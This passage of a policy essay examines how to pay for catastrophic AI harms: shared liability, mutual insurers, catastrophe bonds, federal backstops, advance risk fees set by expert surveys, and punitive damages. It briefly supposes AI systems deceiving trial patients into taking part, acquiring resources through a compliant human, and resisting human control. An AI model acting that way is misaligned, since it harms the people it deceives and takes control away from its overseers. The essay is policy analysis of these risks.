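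Exhausting D's money is also risky, because D might be the company best able to stop the harm from spreading, or it might sell its models and staff to someone more reckless. Friedman therefore considers triggers short of bankruptcy, such as a fixed sum, a percentage of what D can pay or a decision by an official. To limit the damage to incentives, the others' payments could be loans to D, and D could lose access to government grants.

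He also argues that moral hazard already exists, because victims bear the losses that a bankrupt developer can't pay. His scheme would shift those losses to companies that can help reduce them. This is a good argument as long as those companies can still pay after the disaster.

### A mutual insurer

Developers facing a share of their rivals' losses might want to insure against it together. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose a mutual that would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that courts are too slow for this, and that most lawsuits end in settlements without any expert investigation of what went wrong. (The three work for a company that sells AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.)

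A mutual insurer returns its surplus to its members, so they benefit directly when there are fewer accidents. Members of the nuclear industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, must also join an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

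One objection is that a few developers cannot spread risk well. Suppose five members each have an independent 1 percent chance a year of causing a $20 billion loss.

| | Each developer alone | Mutual of five |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per developer per year | $200 million | $200 million |
| Chance of having to pay in a given year | 1% | 4.9% |
| Each developer's bill for one loss | $20 billion | $4 billion |

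The mutual cuts a member's bill from $20 billion to $4 billion but makes the member almost five times as likely to face one. This helps a developer that could survive losing $4 billion but not $20 billion. However, if all five models shared the same flaw, every member could owe $20 billion at once, and the mutual would not reduce anyone's loss.

Supporters reply that prevention matters more than spreading the risk. With only a few members, the mutual can examine each one closely, and any safety research it pays for helps them all. Trout and colleagues also want the mutual to work with ordinary insurers and reinsurers, but do not expect those companies to supply most of the money.

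Who governs it would matter, because five rivals could agree on standards that suited all of them but protected the public poorly. This is more likely if the law requires proof of negligence, because courts often judge a company's care by what the rest of its industry does. As Trout's 2025 article explains, a monopoly insurer could then reduce its claims by keeping industry standards low. Under strict liability, low standards would not reduce its claims.

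### Catastrophe bonds

Investors outside the AI and insurance industries could provide another layer. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suggest catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. They would work as follows:

1. A developer sets up a separate legal entity, which sells bonds to investors and holds their money in safe assets.
2. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon.
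3. If a defined catastrophe happens, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it.
4. Otherwise, the investors get their money back when the bond ends.

A hazard compensation fund already holds its money when a disaster happens, so its payouts do not depend on whether the developer survives, unlike those from layers that rely on developers' own wealth.

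It is expensive, though. Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year on average. Investors want much more than that in return for an uncertain risk, so the coupon adds a margin of four to six times the expected loss:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

They suppose that five developers would each pay about $10 million a year. The $50 million total would support $500 million of cover at a 10 percent coupon, or about $350 million at 14 percent. They think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made cover compulsory.

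At 10 percent a year, developers would pay as much in ten years as the bonds could ever pay out. If any trigger released all the money and the yearly chance of a trigger were 2 percent, the chance of a payout in those ten years would be only 18 percent. A rich developer might reasonably prefer to save the money itself. Victims would still be better off with the bonds, because the developer's savings might be gone by the time they needed compensation.

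Reti and Weil propose linking each developer's coupon to an independent index of its safety practices, so that safer developers pay less. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year if its coupon fell from 14 percent to 10 percent. That is a small incentive for a frontier developer, though the saving would grow with the amount of cover.

The hardest part of designing the bond is deciding what triggers a payout. A court judgment would be accurate but could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would be quicker but might not reflect the harm done. An index of losses across the industry would avoid disputes over whose model was responsible, but a careful developer's bond could then pay out because of a careless rival's accident. One compromise would be to put the money in escrow after a measurable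 event and release it when a court confirms liability.

One reader of the article asked what it means for an AI to control resources if the account is in the name of a person who does whatever the AI wants. Another pointed out that the worst catastrophes would leave no courts, measurements or industry. The second objection applies to every layer of loss sharing and does not count against using bonds for smaller disasters. The first is more damaging, because investors will not buy a bond if they cannot tell when they would lose their money.

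Reti and Weil say that if the bonds failed to sell, this would suggest that the risk is greater than developers or regulators assume. It could equally mean that the bonds' triggers were vague. Trout and colleagues also doubt that bond prices would reveal much about the risk, because developers know far more about it than investors do. They estimate that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber insurance market.

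### The government's layer

Only a government has enough money to cover losses beyond what developers, insurers and an industry pool can pay. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop in stages, because nobody can set its size responsibly without better data on losses. Developers and insurers would bear roughly the first $500 million, and an industry pool would then pay an amount in the low tens of billions. Both figures are close to those for American nuclear reactors, so they illustrate the structure and are not estimates of how much coverage AI needs. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the government ask insurers to price severe AI scenarios, which could produce some cost estimates sooner.

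CSIS wants the law to define in advance what type of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and which official decides. It cites the case of the drug company Merck, which suffered about $1.4 billion of damage in the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017. Merck's insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. The two sides settled only in January 2024, the day before a hearing in New Jersey's Supreme Court.

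Insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that a special AI program may be unnecessary, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyber. CSIS replies that a backstop would cost nothing if they are right, because it would never pay out. This understates the cost, since a guarantee with a 1 percent yearly chance of paying $50 billion costs $500 million a year on average, even if decades pass without a claim. A backstop could also encourage developers to take more risk.

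Terrorism insurance shows another way to share losses. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the Treasury secretary must first certify an attack. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the covered types of insurance. The government pays 80 percent of losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest. Federal payments begin only if the industry's losses for the year exceed $200 million, and total payouts stop at $100 billion.

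The government can recover its money later through a surcharge on commercial policies. It must do so if insurers together have borne less than an industry-wide threshold. It then collects 140 percent of the difference between what they bore and either the threshold or the total loss, whichever is smaller.

| $ billion | Smaller attack | Larger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Insured loss | 20 | 100 |
| Insurers' deductibles | 8 | 30 |
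| Insurers' 20 percent of the rest | 2.4 | 14 |
| Government's payment | 9.6 | 56 |
| Surcharge the government must collect | 13.4 | 8.4 |

After the smaller attack, policyholders repay the government more than it paid out. After the larger one, taxpayers bear $47.6 billion unless the Treasury uses its power to collect more.

Trout and colleagues call the terrorism program "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. The surcharge makes the "straight subsidy" label somewhat unfair, at least for smaller attacks. But insurers pay nothing for the guarantee beforehand, and policyholders pay the surcharge regardless of how careful they are. An AI program that worked the same way might charge thousands of shops and factories for one developer's mistake.

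The Trump administration has spoken against protecting developers. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI companies. Bessent complained that they were asking for one while warning of a possible extinction-level event. "These labs need to take responsibility for themselves," he told CNBC, adding that they could slow down whenever they wanted.

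Unlike a shield, which takes away victims' right to claim from the developer, a backstop can leave the developer fully liable and pay only what the developer cannot. Bessent could consistently oppose a shield and accept a backstop, although he also rejected the idea that the government would take responsibility in the companies' place.

Trout and colleagues argue that nobody would believe a government that promised not to help, because voters would demand relief after a disaster and the economy might depend on the company that caused it. Developers may therefore expect a rescue whatever Bessent says. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could pay $600 million to remove a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would bankrupt it. The precaution is worth $1 billion to its shareholders. But if they think there is a 50 percent chance that the government would save their shares, the precaution is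 worth only $500 million to them, and they will not pay for it.

Supporters conclude that the government should set terms in advance, since it will probably have to pay anyway. In return for a guarantee, it could demand premiums, security standards and access to information. This makes sense if the guarantee protects victims and not shareholders. A law could state that public money would go to claimants only after the developer's owners had lost everything, and that any later rescue of the company would wipe out their shares. A future Congress could change that law, but shareholders could not count on it doing so.

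### A $50 billion loss and a $5 trillion loss

Suppose all these layers existed with the following limits. The responsible developer has $2 billion of compulsory insurance and a $500 million catastrophe bond. It can raise another $20 billion after the disaster. The other developers together owe up to $15 billion, and the federal backstop pays up to $100 billion. Each layer pays in full before the next one starts.

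| $ billion | $50 billion loss | $5 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | 2 | 2 |
| Catastrophe bond | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Responsible developer | 20 | 20 |
| Other developers | 15 | 15 |
| Federal backstop | 12.5 | 100 |
| Nobody (victims bear it) | 0 | 4,862.5 |
| **Left to the public** | **12.5 (25%)** | **4,962.5 (99%)** |

In the first case, every victim receives full payment and the public's share, $12.5 billion, is small enough for the industry to repay. Repaying it over 25 years at 4 percent interest would cost developers about $800 million a year. Repaying the public's share of the larger loss on the same terms would take about $318 billion a year, more than any levy on AI companies could plausibly raise.

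For the smaller loss, the public's share depends mostly on how much the responsible developer can pay. If the developer could raise $40 billion, the public would pay nothing. If the disaster destroyed all the developer's value, the public would pay $32.5 billion, almost two-thirds of the loss. For the larger loss, the developer's ability to pay hardly changes the public's share. Even if every private layer were ten times as large, the public would still bear 92.5 percent of the loss.

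Developers and insurers together lose $37.5 billion in both cases, so these layers give them no more financial reason to prevent the second disaster than the first, even though the second is 100 times as large.

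## Charging for AI risk in advance and paying for prevention

A government could charge developers for the risk in advance, while they can still pay, and spend the money on making a disaster less likely, rather than waiting to divide the loss afterward.

### Probability times harm

The basic charge is

fee = probability of the disaster × harm it would do

The $500 billion company in an earlier example refused an $8 billion precaution that would have cut the chance of a $10 trillion harm from 2 percent to 1 percent. If it had to pay a fee in advance equal to the expected harm, it would owe $200 billion without the precaution and $100 billion with it, so the precaution would save far more than it cost. But the company expected to earn only $15 billion from the model, so it would probably not release the model at either fee.

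A compensation fund has to be roughly as large as the loss it covers, but a prevention fund can be any size because nobody expects it to pay victims.

The regulator's job is much harder than a court's, though, because a court can add up the damage after an accident. A regulator that charges in advance has to estimate the probability and dollar cost of an accident that has not happened. It also has to know how much each precaution lowers that probability, or careful developers will get no discount.

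For human extinction, the dollar figure outweighs every other factor. American regulators value one life at $10 million. At that rate, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, not counting future generations.

| Chance that a model causes extinction | Fee |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $80 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $80 trillion |

In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a developer with a 1 in 1 million chance of destroying the world and a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion. The gamble is worth $50 billion to the developer on average, so an $80 billion fee would stop it. A fee based on a risk of 1 in 10 million would not.

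### A government indemnity program

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposed a way to set such fees:

1. The government sets a threshold of effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms. Every developer above the threshold must join.
2. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security estimates how much harm each kind of disaster would do.
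3. About once a year, the government asks experts, including the developers, how likely each disaster is.
4. The answers fix a scale of fees until the next survey, and developers pay for each training run.
5. The government spends the money on AI programs in the public interest, including safety research.

If the survey estimated that a model of a certain size had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, a developer would pay a $500 million fee to train a model of that size. A developer that skipped the last survey could not train a new frontier model until it had taken part in another.

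In return, the government would cover losses too large to insure. It couldn't pay anyone after human extinction, so for the worst risks the program is in effect a tax. Trout compares it to a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their activity does to others.

Trout criticizes the indemnity fees that the United States charged nuclear operators, which depended only on a plant's maximum power output. Operators could lower the fees by building a smaller plant but not by running a plant more safely. His own sample question has a similar weakness. Because it is about how likely a disaster is for a model trained on a given amount of compute, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for models trained on the same amount. Trout also mentions individualized fees, but setting them would require experts to judge the safeguards on models that few people outside the company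 have seen.

### How the Bayesian Truth Serum scores answers

The government cannot simply pay experts for being right about a catastrophe. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that an expert who can collect only if the catastrophe does not happen has an incentive to report a risk of zero.

Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It pays at once, by comparing the experts' answers with each other. Each expert chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the group will choose each one. Carvalho and Larson (2011), in *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards*, give the formula, which is as follows without a small adjustment that avoids dividing by zero:

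score = ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ)

Here k is the answer the expert chose, x̄ⱼ is the share of the group that chose answer j, yⱼ is her prediction of that share, and ȳⱼ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. In words:

score = how surprisingly common her answer is − a penalty for mispredicting the group

Suppose the survey asks whether the yearly chance of a disaster is above or below 1 in 1,000. Everyone predicts that 25 percent of the group will say "above", but half the group gives that answer.

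| | Said "above" | Said "below" |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | ln(0.50/0.25) = +0.69 | ln(0.50/0.75) = −0.41 |
| Prediction penalty | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Score | +0.55 | −0.55 |

The scores always add up to zero, so the experts whose answer was surprisingly common are paid by the others.

This rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own view as evidence about what others think. An expert who has seen alarming test results expects some colleagues to have seen similar ones, and expects everyone else to underestimate how many have. She should therefore expect the answer she believes to be more common than people predict.

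The proof needs strong assumptions, which *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists. They include a large group and a common prior, meaning that everyone would agree if they had seen the same evidence. AI experts plainly don't have a common prior. The minimum group size depends on that prior, so the organizer cannot know whether the group is large enough, as *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes.

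The same paper reports that the advantage of honest answers shrinks when people already know how the group tends to answer. Trout would therefore bar participants from polling experts shortly before the government does. But the fee scale would reveal roughly what the last survey found, so the method could work less well after the first year.

The serum also works only with multiple-choice answers. If each choice covered a tenfold range of probabilities, the fee could be several times too high or too low even if every expert answered honestly.

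Trout says that the available studies fit the theory but that more tests are needed. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 such methods, found the evidence sparse and weak and concluded that nobody should use them in policy yet. Most experiments on the serum merely told people that honesty would maximize their pay, and this did work. In one experiment, people gave away 44 percent of their earnings when the donation was real but said they would give 77 percent when it was hypothetical. The assurance brought the hypothetical figure down to 47 percent. But these experiments test whether people believe the assurance, and AI developers would have mathematicians to check it.

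Reciprocal scoring is a simpler method and may be a better place to start. It pays forecasters for coming close to the median answer of a separate group. In a trial with 1,284 people, those told to predict the answers of proven forecasters were about as accurate as those paid for being right, and more accurate than those with no incentive. A drawback for AI is that an expert may leave private knowledge out of her forecast if she doubts the other group has it.

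### Low estimates, collusion and shared mistakes

Developers would want the survey to produce low risk estimates. Suppose a developer's fee is $1 billion, based on the average of 200 answers. By reporting zero risk instead of the average, the developer would save 1/200 of the fee, or $5 million. If lying lowered its score by half a point, the government would have to pay more than $10 million per point to make honesty more profitable than lying. At that rate, an independent expert who scored −0.55 would owe $5.5 million. Few experts would volunteer unless the government covered their losses.

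Trout's other solution is cheaper. The government could ignore a developer's answer when it calculates that developer's own fee, so the answer would affect only rivals' fees. Trout thinks this would make it hard for developers to keep a pact to report low risks. However, it would also reward them for exaggerating risks. Ignoring developers' answers for every fee would remove both incentives, but the government would lose the inside knowledge it wanted from them.

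Collusion is a known weakness of these methods. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) shows for a related method that honest answering stops being stable once a colluding group exceeds a certain size. In an experiment Lehmann describes, online workers who played such a game repeatedly soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more. Workers paid a flat fee were more honest.

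Trout recommends heavy fines for collusion, rewards for whistleblowers and a large majority of independent experts. These measures would probably stop a few developers from controlling the result. Independent experts are harder to identify, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or own shares in one, and others work for groups that campaign about AI risk.

None of this corrects a mistake that all the experts share. The serum compares their answers only with each other, not with events, so experts who all overlook the same danger can score well while the fee is far too low.

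### Spending the fees on safety research

Safety research is a public good. Weil (2024) explains in *The limits of liability* that one company can use an idea without leaving less of it for others, and that ideas are hard to keep secret. Each developer therefore has a reason to let its rivals pay for the research, and liability alone does not fix this.

Trout would use quadratic financing, a matching scheme that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl designed. Developers choose which projects to support, and the government tops up each project according to the formula

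total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one developer's contribution. If one developer gives $100 million to a project, the project gets $100 million and no public money. If five developers give $20 million each, it gets (5 × √20)², or $500 million, of which the government pays $400 million. The extra money goes to research that several developers find useful, which is where each would otherwise wait for the others.

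The formula is easy to cheat. A developer that secretly divided its $100 million among five shell companies would also attract $400 million. Trout acknowledges this and wants defenses against fraud and against developers trading contributions to each other's projects.

He expects the projects to need little vetting, since developers would pick research that lowers their fees. This expectation is reasonable for research on safeguards. But a study that might reveal a new danger could raise everyone's fees, so developers would have little reason to contribute to it. A government that used this scheme should keep some of the money for independent testing and not let developers decide how to spend that share.

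### Charging after a near miss

Weil's proposal for punitive damages would impose the charge only after a smaller accident. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives patients into taking part, and some fall ill. They can sue, and the case shows that the system would deceive people and might have done far more harm in another setting.

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's extra award:

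S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A)

N is the expected harm nobody could compensate, judged by what the developer should have known when it trained or released the model. C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected. The last fraction measures how closely this accident is tied to the catastrophe, compared with the developer's other possible accidents.

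Suppose N is $10 billion, and there is a 10 percent chance of a single warning accident that would do $500 million of compensable harm. C_T is then $50 million. If the accident happens, the victims' combined loss is ten times C_T, so the extra award is ten times N, or $100 billion. A 10 percent chance of paying $100 billion costs the developer $10 billion on average, which equals the harm it risked.

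The article is inconsistent about C_T, defining it as expected harm but later suggesting that courts could use the harm the system actually did. Using actual harm would make C_T $500 million and the award only $10 billion, so the developer would expect to pay one-tenth of what it should.

Many developers could not pay $100 billion. A developer worth $40 billion would expect to lose at most $4 billion, so the proposal can run into the same problem it was meant to solve. The award also has to be larger when warnings are rarer.

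The proposal also works only if the same precautions reduce both ordinary injuries and the risk of catastrophe. Weil measures this with an elasticity. If a precaution that halves the expected injuries also halves the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If it cuts that risk by 10 percent, the elasticity is 0.2. Training a system not to deceive anyone might reduce both risks, while checking a chatbot's refund policy would prevent some lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely.

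In a discussion of his summary article, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* (2024), Weil accepts that developers might suppress warning accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. His formula partly guards against this. If a developer halves the chance of a warning accident but leaves N at $10 billion, the award doubles to $200 billion and its expected cost stays the same. But a developer worth $100 billion could pay only half of that, so halving the chance would save it $5 billion on average.

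American law would have to change too. Punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, the Constitution limits how far they can exceed the actual loss, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislation is more likely than court rulings to make these changes. He was still presenting the idea in a talk at Harvard (2026).

Trout objects that juries' estimates would vary widely and that developers might think it safer to invest in good lawyers than in preventing harm. Weil replies in the interview that juries need only be right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. In a commentary for LawAI, he adds that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the size of that risk. Both replies are fair, but with a yearly fee, developers would at least know the estimate before they trained a model, when they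 could still act on it.

### Apocalypse insurance

Under Trout's program, developers would pay the government for the risk. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* (2023) that they should pay the people whose lives they endanger. He compares imposing a risk that one cannot cover to theft. Developers would have to pay each person in advance for permission to take the risk, because nobody could collect after a catastrophe. If they could not afford that, they would have to stop.

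One reader estimated that charging the AI industry for this risk in advance would come to about $100 billion a year. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, put the chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 at 0.38 percent. The estimate applies that chance to the value of the world, taken as 20 years of its economic output, and divides the result into 77 yearly installments.

That is only about $12.50 a year for each person on Earth. The reader acknowledged that his estimate leaves out the value of human life. If a life is valued at $10 million, a 0.38 percent risk comes to $38,000 a person, or about $490 a year. The industry would then owe almost $4 trillion a year, 40 times as much.

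Other replies questioned the principle:

- A developer could offer to pay out of its future success, for example by promising humanity 91 percent of the universe instead of 90 percent. The promise might be worth more than any premium but would leave people in exactly as much danger.
- Some people would refuse any sum. If everyone must consent, one rich person could block the whole industry.
- A lawmaker who can punish people for predicted harm has a power that is easy to abuse. One reader quoted the libertarian writer Murray Rothbard, who thought a threat had to be "palpable, immediate, and direct" to justify force.

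Soares agreed that the scheme was underspecified and said he had not meant it as a policy. He was arguing that even people who distrust government should object to developers taking this risk for free. The argument succeeds as a moral complaint, but it does not establish how much developers should pay. Soares wants governments to enforce a worldwide shutdown of AI development because he doubts that the world could organize the payments.

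### How much to spend on prevention

Whoever collects the money, a government has to decide how much prevention is worth buying. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, built a model to answer this. A typical person divides her income y between consumption c and safety spending x, and chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

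Here u(c) is her welfare from consuming now, δ(x) is the risk of extinction at the end of the period, V is the value of the rest of her life, and β discounts the future. Jones assumes that spending reduces the risk with diminishing returns:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and α determines how quickly.

In the model's baseline, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The baseline values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

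| Change from the baseline | Recommended spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Spending can remove at most 20 percent of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, such as a risk between 0 and 2 percent. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

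The baseline result looks too high given the model's value of $10 million per life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP each year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $136,000 per person. It cuts each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. The working paper's equation seems to compare the cost of one year's spending with the benefit of ten years' spending.

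Counting all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten in the original equation. A 1 percent risk would then justify no spending, a 5 percent risk would justify 8.3 percent of GDP, and a 10 percent risk would justify 15.8 percent. The simulations use the same equation, so their average is probably too high as well.

Jones's broader conclusion may still be right. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. But the case for enormous spending would then depend on trusting those estimates, whereas he had hoped to make it with a cautious 1 percent.

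In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls the paper "admirably bold" but doubts that the survey answers are reliable. He lists several biases that could distort the survey, including the way it framed its questions, and quotes critics who think its organizers set out to find alarming results. He also raises the possibility of planning for the worst plausible probability instead of an average, which would generally favor more spending.

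His most practical question is whether safety spending and AI development are separate choices. Most safety measures that experts propose would also affect how fast developers build AI. If slowing down is the best way to reduce the risk, much of the cost is lost AI output, and a larger research budget will not buy the same safety.

Jones suggests that a tax on GPUs, the chips that train AI models, could pay for safety research. According to Lashkari, American investment in AI was about 1 percent of GDP at the time, so a tax raising 1 percent of GDP from the industry would have had to equal everything it was investing. Prevention on the scale Jones has in mind would therefore need general taxes too.

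### When a limit works better than a price

A fee works well when the estimates are roughly right. If experts put the chance of a $100 billion loss at 0.5 to 2 percent, the fee should be between $500 million and $2 billion. An error within that range would waste some money or leave developers a little too careless, and the regulator could correct it later.

For extinction risk, the fee in effect either permits or blocks a training run. Suppose a run is worth $20 billion to its developer and the harm is set at $80 quadrillion. The fee then stops the run if the chance of extinction is above 1 in 4 million and allows it otherwise. The decision therefore depends on whether the true chance is 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million, which no survey can determine. If the harm has no upper bound because it includes all future generations, the fee can be set as high as anyone likes.

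In such cases it is more honest to argue directly about a limit. A government could refuse to license models that fail certain tests, cap the size of training runs, or pause them until the tests improve. Martin Weitzman, the economist behind the dismal theorem, argued in 1974 that when regulators are unsure what compliance will cost, a limit tends to work better than a price if the harm rises steeply past some point. A price works better if the cost of compliance rises more steeply than the harm. A model that can resist human control may be far more dangerous than one that nearly can, which favors a limit near that point.

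However, a fee that tracks risk rewards every precaution, including ones the regulator never thought of, while a license rewards a developer only for passing the test. Weil makes a similar argument for liability. Developers know more than Congress about making models safe, so he wants a policy that gives them a reason to use that knowledge.

He is less keen on a flat AI tax because two models of the same size can carry very different risks. He adds that if regulators could measure those risks exactly, they could simply decide which models to allow.

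Limits and fees can both push development abroad. Weil thinks a worldwide ban would be extremely hard to enforce. Jones told Gilson that countries might control advanced AI through treaties and international institutions, as they do nuclear weapons. But he worries about a technology that gives eight billion people access to "the red button".

A government could also use both tools for different risks. It could withhold a license from any model if a substantial minority of qualified experts thought its chance of causing extinction was above, say, 1 in 100,000, and reconsider after more testing. The experts would still have to judge the risk, but only whether it exceeded that threshold. Developers of licensed models would then pay a fee that covered only disasters short of extinction, so nobody would have to multiply a disputed probability of extinction by $80 quadrillion to set it.
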